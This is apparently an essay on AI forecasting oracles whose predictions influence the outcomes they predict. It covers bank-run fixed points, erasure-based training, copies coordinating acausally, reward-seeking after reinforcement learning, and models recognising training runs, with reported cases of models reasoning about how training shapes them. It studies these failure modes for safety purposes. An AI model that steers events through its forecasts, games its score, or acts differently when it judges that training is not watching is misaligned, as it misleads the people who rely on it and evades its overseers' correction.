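*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes an oracle that can honestly announce either an 80 percent chance of A and a 20 percent chance of B, or a 30 percent chance of A and a 70 percent chance of B, because either forecast would be accurate once announced. Hudson and Treutlein point out that an oracle maximising its expected score would choose 80/20, while one that merely reports its estimates truthfully would need some other tiebreaker.

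The oracle chooses 80/20 over 30/70 because 80/20 is easier to predict. Under the quadratic score, 80/20 earns 0.68 and 30/70 earns 0.58. Under the logarithmic score, the figures are −0.50 and −0.61. These scores don't depend on what A and B are, so if A is a war and B is a peace agreement, the oracle makes war more likely even though it has no preference between them.

*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarises a short story about a forecasting system with the same preference. The system is built to maximise accuracy and ends up nudging the world towards being legible and predictable. Hudson and Treutlein say that because life is chaotic, a world might be easiest to predict if humanity had died out or a hostile superintelligence controlled everyone.

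We can infer little from the direction of this pull about how far a given oracle could go. On a single question, the oracle can produce only those probabilities that its readers' reactions allow. No forecast about this bank can make a run more than 94.6 percent likely, and none can affect human survival. The stark version needs an oracle with much more influence, such as one whose long answers readers follow in detail, or one that pursues the same end over many questions.

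Strictly proper scores favour extremes, which are usually but not always the most predictable outcomes. G is strictly convex (it always curves upwards), so a fixed point between two others can't have the best score of the three. Therefore, no strictly proper score would make 0.6 the best of the bank's fixed points. If the score treats the two outcomes alike, the best fixed point is the one closest to certainty. A score that treats them differently can favour a less predictable one. For example, if the bank's only fixed points had been 0.1 and 0.6, the exponential score that rewards high probabilities more would have favoured 0.6.

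### Steering with forecasts that are always right

A predictor can steer outcomes without ever misreporting a probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives an example in which a number moves up or down by 1 at each step. Before each step, the predictor announces the probability of an upward move. If the announced probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true probability, so every forecast in that range is a fixed point.

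Suppose the predictor announces a 3/4 chance of an upward move whenever the number is below 100, 1/4 whenever it is above 100, and 1/2 at 100. Starting from 0, the number rises by half a unit per step on average and reaches 100 after about 200 steps. It then spends about 78 percent of its time within one unit of 100. The forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, since the number rises after a forecast of 3/4 exactly three-quarters of the time.

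The bonus test can miss this predictor if it goes to 100 for its own sake. The paper's remedy is a property called consequence-invariance, which means that the predictor gives the same answers after all the possible futures are relabelled. The relabelling must leave the past alone and swap only futures that were equally likely beforehand. In the example, one permitted relabelling exchanges up and down. A predictor that pushes the number towards 100 from both sides would push it towards −100 after this relabelling, so it isn't invariant. An invariant predictor has to pull as strongly towards the mirror-image target as towards the original.

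Consequence-invariance therefore catches some preferences that the bonus test misses, but only where there is a symmetry. A predictor that pushes the number towards 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. The mirror argument also depends on all announcements being equally likely beforehand. For the bank, exchanging "run" and "no run" would be a permitted relabelling only if the two started on an equal footing, and they don't. The paper presents the property as a specification because it would be hard to check from a predictor's answers. The requirement applies to the training process, so some of the predictors it produces may lack the property.

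The paper also suggests a rougher sign of intention, which is that the system reliably produces an outcome it would almost never reach without aiming for it. A number that stays near 100 for thousands of steps shows this sign, but a single forecast of 0.9 before one bank run does not.

### Steering from one question to the next

So far, the oracle has been myopic, optimising only its score on the current question. A predictor that also optimises later scores has many more incentives to favour one outcome over another, and small differences in its goal can create opposite incentives. Hudson and Treutlein compare maximising total accuracy, which rewards a rapid stream of questions, preferably easy ones, with minimising total inaccuracy, which rewards avoiding questions altogether. On ordinary training data, where answers don't affect what people ask next, the two goals reward the same forecasts.

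In the bank example, suppose a run would close the bank for good, and the newspaper asks about it every month until then. The oracle always announces the same probability, either 0.1 or 0.9. On a single question, either announcement earns 0.82, which is 0.18 short of a perfect score.

- If it always announces 0.1, the bank lasts ten forecasts on average. The total score is 8.2 and the total shortfall is 1.8.
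- If it always announces 0.9, the bank lasts about 1.1 forecasts. The total score is 0.91 and the total shortfall is 0.2.

An oracle that maximises its total score keeps the bank alive, and one that minimises its total shortfall destroys it. If the government promised to reopen the bank after every run, so that the questions continued either way, both oracles would be indifferent again. Depositors could react to the forecast in the same way in all these cases. Only the consequences of a run have changed, so this counts as steering under the test above.

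An oracle needs very little concern for the future to produce this result. It could be myopic except for using later questions to break ties. The bank's two stable fixed points are tied, so the tiebreaker would decide between a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of a run. In the moving-number example, announcing 1/4 and announcing 3/4 earn the same quadratic score at every step, so an oracle with such a tiebreaker could move the number anywhere without losing accuracy. Hudson and Treutlein consider such an oracle dangerous but think it unlikely, because they see no clear way for training to produce a myopic system that still uses future effects as a tiebreaker. They expect a myopic oracle to announce either the first fixed point it finds or, if it knows of several, the most accurate one.

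An oracle might also steer outcomes to make its past forecasts come true. It could do this if it aims for forecasts that turn out to be accurate, rather than forecasts that have the best expected score when it makes them. For example, if it announced in March that a bank would fail by June, it could answer an April question about interest rates in a way that makes the failure more likely. The two aims are equivalent in training if the oracle never gets a chance to intervene between a forecast and its outcome.

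#### Coordinating with copies

Myopia is supposed to remove these incentives, but whether it does depends on how the oracle reasons about copies of itself. A causal reasoner treats its copies' answers as given. An acausal reasoner treats its own choice as evidence of what its copies choose, since they run the same program. It therefore picks the policy that would be best if they all followed it.

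Suppose two identical oracles each have 1 percent of their answers erased and are scored only on those (all the numbers here are invented). If an oracle shades an answer by 0.05 and that answer is erased, its quadratic score falls by 0.005. If people read the shaded answer instead, the other oracle's event becomes a little more predictable, which raises that oracle's score by 0.02 if it is being scored. A causal oracle has nothing to gain by shading its own answers. But if both oracles shade, each gains about 0.015 per scored answer, because the other oracle's answer reaches readers 99 percent of the time. An acausal oracle would therefore shade, even though it cares only about its score on the current question.

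This is the general weakness described in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, which argues that such reasoning defeats both counterfactual oracles and "low-bandwidth" ones, whose answers must be very short. Erasure stops an oracle from benefiting from its own influence on readers, but several oracles can still benefit from one another's influence.

The same arrangement could link an oracle to its own past and future versions. Hudson and Treutlein think this is especially likely if the oracle expects more questions before the current one is settled. They expect acausal oracles to be better at subtle, long-term manipulation, and causal ones to be more prone to overt self-fulfilling prophecies at critical moments. The arithmetic above assumes that each oracle recognises the other, can work out which way to shade its prediction, and trusts the resemblance between them. It does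 not show whether training would produce a system that reasons like this.

### Do self-fulfilling forecasts look good to their readers?

If an oracle does steer outcomes, its readers have some protection because it acts only through them. Hudson and Treutlein's conjecture that fixed points tend to look good to their readers is based on this. If the oracle forecasts a disaster with high probability p, readers should try to prevent it, which should push the reaction function f(p) well below p and leave no fixed point at high values of p.

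Selecting for futures that look good is normally dangerous because, under enough pressure, appearance comes at the expense of substance. Hudson and Treutlein think the danger is smaller here because the forecast only has to look good enough for readers to go along with it. Past that point, the oracle gains nothing by making it more attractive. This holds only if making a forecast more attractive eventually stops making people follow it more reliably. Otherwise, a score-maximising oracle would gain by making its forecast rosier, whether or not it had anything good to offer.

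Bank runs and panic selling are exceptions. Suppose a depositor would lose $50 by leaving money in the bank during a run, and $10 in interest and fees by withdrawing it now. If the published probability of a run is 0.1, leaving the money in costs $5 on average, so the depositor leaves it. If the probability is 0.9, leaving it in costs $45 on average, so the depositor withdraws. Everyone may think a run would be a disaster, but no single depositor can prevent it by leaving their money in.

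In other cases, as Hudson and Treutlein note, people may not realise that their own actions lead to the bad outcome. For example, drivers who read a forecast that their city will run short of fuel may fill their tanks and cause the shortage, then blame it on suppliers.

A third kind of exception is when the harm falls on someone other than the readers. Hudson and Treutlein mention real prediction markets on whether a particular person would find a romantic partner. A high probability suggests the person is desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either could affect whether potential partners get in touch. Readers who see a low probability and look elsewhere may not notice any loss. The person it describes is harmed, but can't make the forecast false by disliking it.

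The conjecture is most convincing for forecasts about a single decision-maker who reads the answer, bears the consequences and can change course alone. It is less convincing for forecasts about bank runs, share prices and reputations, which depend on many people reacting to one another. These forecasts are also among the most likely to have several fixed points.

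## Which of these behaviours would training produce?

If the newspaper's oracle can foresee erasure, three rules fit its training data equally well: report the answer that would be correct if it were erased, seek consistency, or maximise the score. How the oracle behaves when people read its answers then depends on which rule a network learns most easily, what it had learned before, and how developers choose among the networks they train.

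### Is honesty the simpler rule?

Hudson and Treutlein give a reason to expect honesty. An honest oracle and a score-maximising one both have to estimate the probability of a run. The honest oracle reports that estimate, while the score-maximiser also calculates which report would score highest. During training, under a proper scoring rule, that is always the honest report, so the extra calculation doesn't improve the score and training doesn't select for it.

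This argument counts against score-maximising, but it doesn't settle whether the network would predict what will happen or what would happen if nobody read the answer. The second takes fewer steps, because the network doesn't have to model depositors' reactions or search for a fixed point. But the first may be easier for a network that already predicts people well, since it doesn't require supposing something false. It is unclear which would be simpler for a large network.

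The argument also says more about what training builds than about what it removes. Consider a very small model whose answer is

a + b·r,

where r is 1 if the input shows that people will read the answer and 0 if it shows that the device will erase it. With squared error and an outcome y, the gradient for b is 2(a + b·r − y)·r. In erased months r is 0, so this gradient is zero and b keeps the value it started with, while a settles at 0.3. If b starts at 0, the newspaper prints 0.3. If b starts at 0.6, perhaps because of some earlier training, the newspaper prints 0.9, however many erased months the model has learned from.

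Developers often add weight decay, a mild preference for simplicity that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If it shrank b by 0.01 percent per step, b would fall only from 0.6 to about 0.22 after 10,000 steps, and the newspaper would print 0.52. If the draw were unforeseeable, r would be 1 in erased months too, so training would bring a + b to 0.3, and the newspaper would print 0.3 whatever value b started with. A real network uses the same parameters in erased and read months, so training on erased months will change its answers in read months, though not necessarily towards 0.3.

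### Knowledge that training didn't supply

A capable model can infer that self-fulfilling answers exist without having encountered one in training. It can infer this from two facts, that people act on forecasts and that its own answers are forecasts. A language model hardly needs to infer it, since bank runs and self-fulfilling prophecies are common topics in its training text.

In one extreme version of the worry, an oracle that completes text considers the possibility that a hostile AI has taken over and filled the solar system with copies of one completion, chosen because it would make the oracle hostile too. If that completion dominates the futures the oracle considers, the oracle outputs it, becomes hostile and brings about the takeover it predicted. This seems far-fetched, because the oracle would need to give substantial weight to a takeover caused mainly by its own answer.

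The bank case needs no such story, but an oracle can know that a forecast of 0.9 would come true without having a reason to announce it. That knowledge makes it possible for an oracle to seek consistency or maximise its score, but it gives an oracle that reports the erased-case answer no reason to change its forecast.

### Could an oracle come to care about later questions?

Scoring each question separately might still produce an oracle that optimizes for performance on later questions. Participants in the discussion of Dai's post on counterfactual oracles disagreed about this in 2019. One described a learning algorithm that uses only the result of the current episode. It replaces all the model's parameters with random ones if the model fails and leaves them unchanged if the model succeeds. Over enough episodes, this favours models that make their own future episodes easy.

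The effect can be strong. Suppose an ordinary model succeeds in 90 percent of episodes, and a model that uses its answers to keep later questions easy succeeds in 99 percent. The algorithm then keeps the first for 10 episodes on average and the second for 100. If random replacements are equally likely to be of either type, the algorithm spends about 91 percent of its time with the second, even though it never compares results across episodes.

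Gradient descent changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on the current episode, so it moves the model away from any behaviour that sacrifices current accuracy for later gains. Dai therefore thought it unlikely that an oracle would get stuck in a farsighted state. If some parameters control how far ahead the model plans, gradient descent should keep adjusting them until the model stops planning beyond the current question.

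The reply was that farsighted models might be easier for training to find. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, a model often has to plan over many steps within an episode. If its actions in one episode can affect the next, a model that has learned to plan ahead may well keep planning past the point where the designers chose to end the episode. Dai answered that a counterfactual oracle trained by supervised learning gives only one answer per episode, so it doesn't learn to plan ahead within an episode and has no such planning to carry into the next.

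Dai's answer is persuasive for a network that starts from random parameters and can't foresee erasure. It is weaker for an oracle built from a language model that has already been through reinforcement learning, because that model already has planning habits. It also assumes that farsightedness lowers the oracle's score in the erased months. If the oracle can recognise those months, it can give 0.3 in all of them and plan ahead only in the others, and the gradient on its farsightedness is then zero, as it was for b. Hudson and Treutlein think it plausible that training produces myopic oracles by default, but say that developers can neither guarantee this nor check it with current methods.

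### Selection outside the gradient

Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the best. The versions may be checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) or may use different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). If developers judge the versions by how accurate their published forecasts were, they favor versions whose forecasts helped bring about the predicted outcome, even though no gradient ever rewarded that influence.

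Suppose four checkpoints of the bank's oracle can predict when their answers will be erased. All four report 0.3 in erased months, but each gives a different forecast when it predicts that people will read it. Their average quadratic scores are as follows.

| Published forecast | Score in erased months | Score in read months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.623 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
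| 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.892 |

A team that compared the two checkpoints by the accuracy of their published forecasts would discard the one that reports the erased-case answer and keep the one that makes a run almost certain. With about 18 published forecasts from each, the expected gap in their scores would be twice its standard error.

An unforeseeable draw doesn't solve this problem. A checkpoint that reports 0.2 in every month scores 0.56 in erased months, slightly worse than the 0.58 for reporting 0.3. But publishing 0.2 lowers the chance of a run to 0.158 and scores 0.73 in read months, well above 0.623. If checkpoints are compared by their published forecasts, the less honest one wins, and the comparison in effect turns the read months into training data.

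In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of selection on very small learners. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner could do better by behaving in some way but learns as though it couldn't. Changing the learning algorithm can reveal the incentive, even if the performance measure stays the same.

Their first test is a prediction problem with two random targets. Both have mean zero, so the best honest prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second target, the first target has no variance at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second target but removes all the unpredictable error on the next step's first target. A learner passes the test if it ignores this opportunity.

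Plain gradient descent passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and randomly changes their hyperparameters. With large populations, the learners often failed the test by sacrificing accuracy on one target to make the other easier to predict. Failures were more common when replacements were more frequent.

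The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the reward in the current round by half a point but lowers it in the next by one point. The learners were supposed to maximize only the current round's reward, so they should always have defected. Those trained with a basic reinforcement learning method did, but adding population-based training again produced cooperation.

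Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, also failed without selection among learners, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three out of five runs. A learner that usually repeats its last move tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, which is when rewards are higher. It therefore credits today's cooperation with the benefit of yesterday's. This result weakens the case for myopia by default, because the designers had set the algorithm to ignore future rewards completely.

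Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions change both readers' interests and which readers stay. In 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made the audience drift faster and its interests change more. The training increased drift only among recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy and reduced it among less accurate ones.

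Their remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so a learner that makes its environment easier leaves the benefit to the next one. It nearly eliminated the problem in both tests, with some exceptions for small populations, but it didn't work well in the news simulation. Comparing checkpoints on the same erased months has a similar effect. A published forecast that makes the economy more predictable helps every checkpoint equally, so it gives none of them an advantage.

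These learners had only a few parameters or a single small network, and the designers built the opportunity for influence into each environment. The experiments show that the choice of algorithm can reveal an incentive, but they don't show how often this would happen in a large model. None of the learners read or reasoned about its audience, as a modern forecaster can.

### Forecasters and score-seekers today

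Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Many of them are language models with good research tools. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* asks whether models fine-tuned for forecasting could outperform the off-the-shelf models that have done best in tournaments.

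Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes one such model, which is about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting and costs a fifteenth as much per forecast. As a demonstration, the model made 100,000 forecasts of revenue and earnings for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. The forecasts cover what would happen with and without each of 50 scenarios.

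If a forecasting model learns from questions whose outcomes were settled before it answered, its training answers can't have affected those outcomes. This training has the same gap as training on old bank records. It also lacks the protection of a draw the model can't foresee, because the model never makes those forecasts for an audience. High accuracy on such questions doesn't show what the model would do if investors traded on its forecasts.

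Alexander lists conditional forecasting as an open challenge, such as predicting how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. The reaction function is a set of such forecasts, each giving the chance of a run if the paper prints a certain number. A model that is bad at them can't reliably find a fixed point or a high-scoring forecast, even if it tries. This limits steering for now, but forecasting companies have good reason to make their models better at conditional forecasting.

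There is also direct evidence on whether training makes models seek high scores. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave two copies of a model different invented documents to learn from. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain style of code and EU law requires the opposite style. In the second copy's documents, the law requires the first style and the grader rewards the opposite one. If the first copy uses the first style in 70 percent of its answers and the second copy uses it in 40 percent (invented figures), the 30-point gap measures how far the model favours what the grader rewards over what the law requires.

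They applied this test to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, and the model sided with the grader more often as training went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce score-seeking, but doesn't always. Neither experiment involved forecasts that change their own outcomes, but a developer who builds an oracle on a score-seeking model would start with something like the unwanted b in the small model above.

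### Can a model tell when it is in training?

A model that treats readers differently has to recognise when an answer might count for training. Models can often distinguish tests from real use, and there are now signs of a related ability concerning training.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) studied a cue outside the text. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal signals to zero and scales up the rest. Developers normally switch it off when people use the model. The researchers applied dropout or random noise to the signals for one sentence in a prompt, then asked the model which of two sentences they had disturbed. When the disturbance was strong enough, all eight open models reached at least about 80 percent accuracy, and most reached 100 percent.

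The models didn't just pick the disturbed sentence regardless of the question. When asked which sentence was about animals, for example, they stayed above 95 percent accuracy at disturbance levels they could already detect. When shown a single undisturbed sentence, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6 percent of the time. Naming the type of disturbance was harder. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B got better at telling dropout from noise as the disturbance grew stronger, though most of the others could learn the difference from labelled examples in the prompt.

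This matters for erasure because the network may run twice on the same question. The oracle answers before the draw, so its original answer can't depend on the result. But if the device erases the answer, the training software will often run the network again to compute the gradient, this time with dropout on. The network would then see dropout in every training pass and never when it answers for readers. Training would shape what it says with dropout on, and the guarantee for read answers would disappear even with a perfectly random draw. Developers can avoid this by using the same settings for training passes and for answers. Many recent language models don't use dropout, and Fornasiere and colleagues show only that models can detect it, not that any model uses it to recognise training.

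They also cite a report from Anthropic that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a language model, occasionally reasons that an action it takes now could be reinforced and become more common in future models, and takes this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman, both of Apollo Research, hadn't tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tasks didn't mention training. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could protect other goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it grew out of reward-seeking and reasoning about the training set-up during reinforcement learning.

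OpenAI reports similar reasoning by an internal model during reinforcement learning, including cases in which the model considered how training might favour one forecast over another. An oracle that reasoned this way could work out that the answers people read give no training signal and so can't change its parameters. If it couldn't predict which answers would be erased, there would still be a 1 percent chance that training would correct any given dishonest answer. A model that cared enough about one forecast might take that chance. Random erasure is therefore better at preventing a general habit of steering than a single attempt on a question the model cares about unusually strongly.

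### How rare are dangerous predictors?

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* examines what fraction of all the predictors that training might produce are dangerous, and how much training could increase that fraction. It defines a predictor as dangerous if using it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that always declines to answer.

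The argument sorts predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's parameters are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. At every stage of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

The bound holds because training multiplies the dangerous fraction in each band by at most C_bad, so no band ends with a fraction above C_bad · R_shell. The average over the bands can't exceed that. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band at the start, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

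The formal result requires a finite C_bad and a training process that can't produce predictors that had zero probability at the start. Everything else depends on whether C_bad and R_shell are small, and nobody can compute either of them directly. The paper argues that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In its example, a chatbot harms 100 users by making an error at each of 100 critical turns per user. If 1 percent of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The case for a small C_bad is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

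The striking number relies on an independence assumption that the theorem doesn't make, and that assumption fails for steering. A single rule, "choose the forecast with the highest score", would produce thousands of coordinated answers. Very few random networks would implement such a rule, so R_shell could still be tiny. C_bad is less certain, because training a network to answer difficult questions well might also give it a general ability to search for high-scoring answers. If developers start from an existing language model instead of random parameters, even R_shell may be large.

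The bank example shows where the argument stops helping. The paper's predictor has a guardrail that withholds a forecast if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. The newspaper has no guardrail, so a single published forecast of 0.9 is enough to cause harm. If consistency-seeking predictors began with uniformly random guesses, 40 percent of them would end at 0.9, so R_shell is 0.4. If C_bad is above 2.5, the bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing.

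*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also suggests testing its claim by training networks from many random starting points, then searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

### An experiment that would separate the rules

None of these studies trained a capable model on erased episodes and then tested it on episodes where people read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke ran this test on a small network that predicted company profits, but the network had learned nothing about how readers react, so it could hardly have done more than repeat the answers it gave in erased episodes. A decisive experiment needs a model that can predict how readers will react and has an opportunity to influence them.

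The reaction function f(p) = 0.85p + 0.09 would suit the main test. Suppose the event has probability 0.3 if nobody sees a forecast, and the oracle receives the quadratic score. The only fixed point is 0.6 and the best-scoring forecast is 1.0, so the three main rules give clearly different answers. The experimenters could then change what the oracle gains. In one condition, they would use the prompt to promise the oracle a bonus of 0.1 whenever the event doesn't happen. In another, there would be no bonus, but the event would end the series of questions.

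| Rule | Standard score | Bonus if no event | Event ends the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the erased-case answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Seek consistency | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maximise the current score | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Maximise the total score | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

An answer between 0.3 and 0.6 would also indicate how many times the oracle corrects for its readers. Starting from 0.3, one correction would give 0.345 and three would give 0.416. The bank's reaction function has three fixed points, so it could then be used to test which one a consistency-seeking model reaches and whether the answer changes with the wording of the question. Adding a bonus for one outcome would show whether the score attached to each fixed point affects the choice. A reaction function that stays at 0.3 whatever the forecast would serve as a control, since every rule should then give 0.3.

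The second thing to vary is how well the model can foresee erasure. In one version, nothing in the input would reveal it. In a second, a line of text would announce it, and in a third, that line would be right only 90 percent of the time. A fourth would give no hint in the text but use dropout only in training passes. If the argument about random erasure is right, the first version should produce answers near 0.3 whatever the reaction function. The second version would test the simplicity argument, because the rules fit its erased episodes equally well.

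An answer of 0.3 would mean little if the model couldn't predict how readers react. The experimenters should also train it to predict what happens after somebody else publishes a randomly chosen forecast. This would teach it how readers react without rewarding it for its own influence. Before the main test, they could check that it predicts about 0.685 when told that another forecaster has announced 0.7.

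Researchers should repeat the training with different starting models, including a small network with random parameters, a language model before reinforcement learning and the same model afterwards. The o3 result suggests that the language model would steer most often after reinforcement learning. For each starting model, they could also compare choosing the final checkpoint by accuracy in erased episodes with choosing it by accuracy in read episodes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which could help explain any increase in steering.

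The number of separate training runs matters more than the number of questions, because a few dozen questions would usually be enough to identify the rule a model follows. If none of 30 runs produced a steering oracle, the true rate could still be almost 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A capable model might also recognise simulated readers and behave better than it would with real ones. To check for this, the experimenters could show some forecasts to paid volunteers in a game like a bank run. Each player would decide whether to withdraw a small deposit, and those who stayed in would lose money if most others withdrew.

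## Can erased episodes themselves teach an oracle to predict fixed points?

Erased episodes can teach an oracle to predict fixed points if people read somebody else's forecast while the oracle's own answer stays hidden. The erased months discussed so far had no published forecast, but the device hides only one oracle's answer, so depositors could still read another forecast of the same bank run. That forecast would change the outcome that the automatic scorer compares with the hidden answer.

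The oracle still learns the probability of a run given that the device erased its answer, but this is no longer the probability of a run when depositors have read nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke show the difference with two oracles, whose erasures are E₁ and E₂. Users want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome if nobody reads either answer. The first oracle learns to report E(F | E₁), which may depend on people reading the second oracle's answer.

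### How other forecasts get in

A rival's oracle may answer the same question. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own answer, but takes into account that people will see the other's. If one forecast isn't a fixed point, the other oracle corrects for its effect, the first corrects for that new forecast, and so on, until both predict a fixed point. These oracles reason about each other, but a commenter on Dai's post about counterfactual oracles suggested that they could also learn from each other's published answers during training.

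Users may also repeat the question. Hudson and Treutlein expect this because the people running an oracle want all their questions answered and can easily rephrase one after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. In a sample entry for *Contest*, the programmers also don't ask again for a month, "neither to this Oracle nor to any other". A ban on repeating the exact wording is easy to enforce, but a newspaper could get around it by asking for the bank's share price at the end of the month, from which readers could infer the chance of a run.

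Suppose the newspaper keeps asking until an answer isn't erased, and the oracle always answers p because it can't tell a repeat from a first attempt. Depositors then read p even in months when an answer was erased, so the probability of a run is f(p), and training can settle only where f(p) = p. The 0.3 probability of a run when depositors read no prediction plays no part. If the oracle can count the attempts and the newspaper gives up after two, the second answer is 0.3, because depositors read nothing when it is erased. The second answer has a 1% chance of being erased, so the first answer is 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × f(0.3), or 0.247. Allowing a third attempt lowers the first answer to 0.196, because each extra attempt applies f roughly once more.

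People may also turn to a substitute, since, as Hudson and Treutlein point out, users will want to replace a missing oracle. If the newspaper prints the old statistical model's 0.2, and depositors trust that figure as much as the oracle's, the oracle learns to report 0.158. If the substitute figure is always 0.9, the oracle learns to report 0.9.

### Two oracles and one bank

Suppose two newspapers each have an erasure-trained oracle and ask it about the bank every month. Each newspaper's device independently erases 1 percent of its oracle's answers, and one published forecast affects depositors as much as two matching ones. The following calculation is new and uses the bank's reaction function from earlier.

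When the first oracle's answer is erased, the second newspaper still prints its forecast p 99 percent of the time, which makes the probability of a run f(p). In the other 1 percent of cases nobody reads a forecast, and the probability is 0.3. Training therefore moves the first oracle's answer towards

T(p) = 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × f(p).

If both oracles report p, training leaves them unchanged only where T(p) = p, which holds at about 0.103, 0.614 and 0.882. The slope of T at the middle solution is about 1.2, so training moves the oracles away from it. They end at 0.103 or 0.882, close to the bank's stable fixed points, and no longer learn 0.3. Even if both start at 0.3, their target is 0.247, and once they reach that, the target falls to 0.197 and then 0.157. This resembles the repeated correction of a consistency-seeking oracle, but it happens through depositors and training, and neither oracle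 needs to model people's reactions to forecasts.

In any equilibrium for this bank, the two oracles must give the same answer. If the first reported a higher probability than the second, the second would learn from months in which depositors had read the higher figure. Because f is increasing over the relevant range, the second oracle's target would be higher than the first's, which is a contradiction.

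When a higher forecast makes the event less likely, two oracles can instead learn opposite answers. Suppose the probability of a jam on the road is 1.25 − 1.5p, cut off at 0 and 1, when drivers see a forecast p, and 0.5 when they see none. If one oracle reports 0.995 and the other 0.005, each is right on its own erased days, because drivers cause a jam when they see only the low forecast and avoid the road when they see only the high one. Training in small steps would bring a single consistency-seeking oracle to 0.5, but it pushes these two apart. On the 98 percent of days when drivers see both forecasts, at least one must be badly wrong.

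Adding more oracles makes the problem worse for the bank. With three oracles, if the first one's answer is erased, the chance that nobody reads any forecast falls to one in 10,000, and the solutions lie within 0.0002 of the original fixed points.

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) studies a more general version, in which several learners influence one another's data. It proves that exactly one stable equilibrium exists if the data don't react too strongly and certain other conditions hold. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that repeated retraining converges to this equilibrium. The bank reacts slightly too strongly for this guarantee, so two oracles can end up at either of two answers. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends its own result for no-regret learners to many predictors. It doesn't limit how strongly the data react, but it guarantees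 only that a mixture of the predictors' past models is stable.

### Why the oracle looks properly trained

Each of the bank's two oracles has a low loss in its own erased months. An oracle that correctly reports 0.3 when nobody reads a forecast has an expected squared error of 0.21. A contaminated oracle has an error of about 0.093 if it settles at 0.103, or 0.104 if it settles at 0.882. Developers watching the training loss would see it fall by half and have no reason to suspect a problem.

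Checking the oracle's calibration wouldn't help either. When the oracle answers 0.103, runs follow about 10.3 percent of the erased answers and about 10.1 percent of the published ones. The discrepancy appears only in months when both devices erase, which happens for one question in 10,000. Runs then occur 30 percent of the time. The two newspapers would need about 22 such cases, or 220,000 questions, for the gap between 0.103 and 0.3 to reach twice its standard error. They would also have to compare records, since neither knows when the other's device has erased an answer.

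Choosing checkpoints by their accuracy in erased months can also fail because of contamination. Suppose developers test each checkpoint in different months, and the newspaper repeats its question until it gets an answer. The checkpoint that always reports 1.0 then scores highest in erased months too, because those months now reward influence as read months do.

### Is it bad to learn a fixed point?

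In the discussion of *Contest*, Christiano accepted that ordinary training on data from a world full of machine-learning systems converges to a fixed point, but asked why that was bad. He wanted to get useful work from machine learning without introducing powerful optimisation that works against people, and from that perspective he didn't think convergence was a problem.

The two-oracle case partly supports Heitzig. Each oracle is scored only when its answer is hidden, so plain training on its own score gives it no reason to steer the outcome. The resulting forecast is also nearly correct after publication, which is what Heitzig wants for readers like the depositor. But the bank supervisor can no longer find out what would happen without a forecast. The forecast also depends on where training starts. If both oracles start above 0.614, their final forecasts make a run very likely, although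 no one chose that outcome.

### Uncertainty about the erased world

One entrant in *Contest* argued that an oracle would also give more self-confirming answers if it were less certain. After an erasure, people might still come to believe the hidden prediction for some other reason and make it come true, and such possibilities give that prediction a high expected score.

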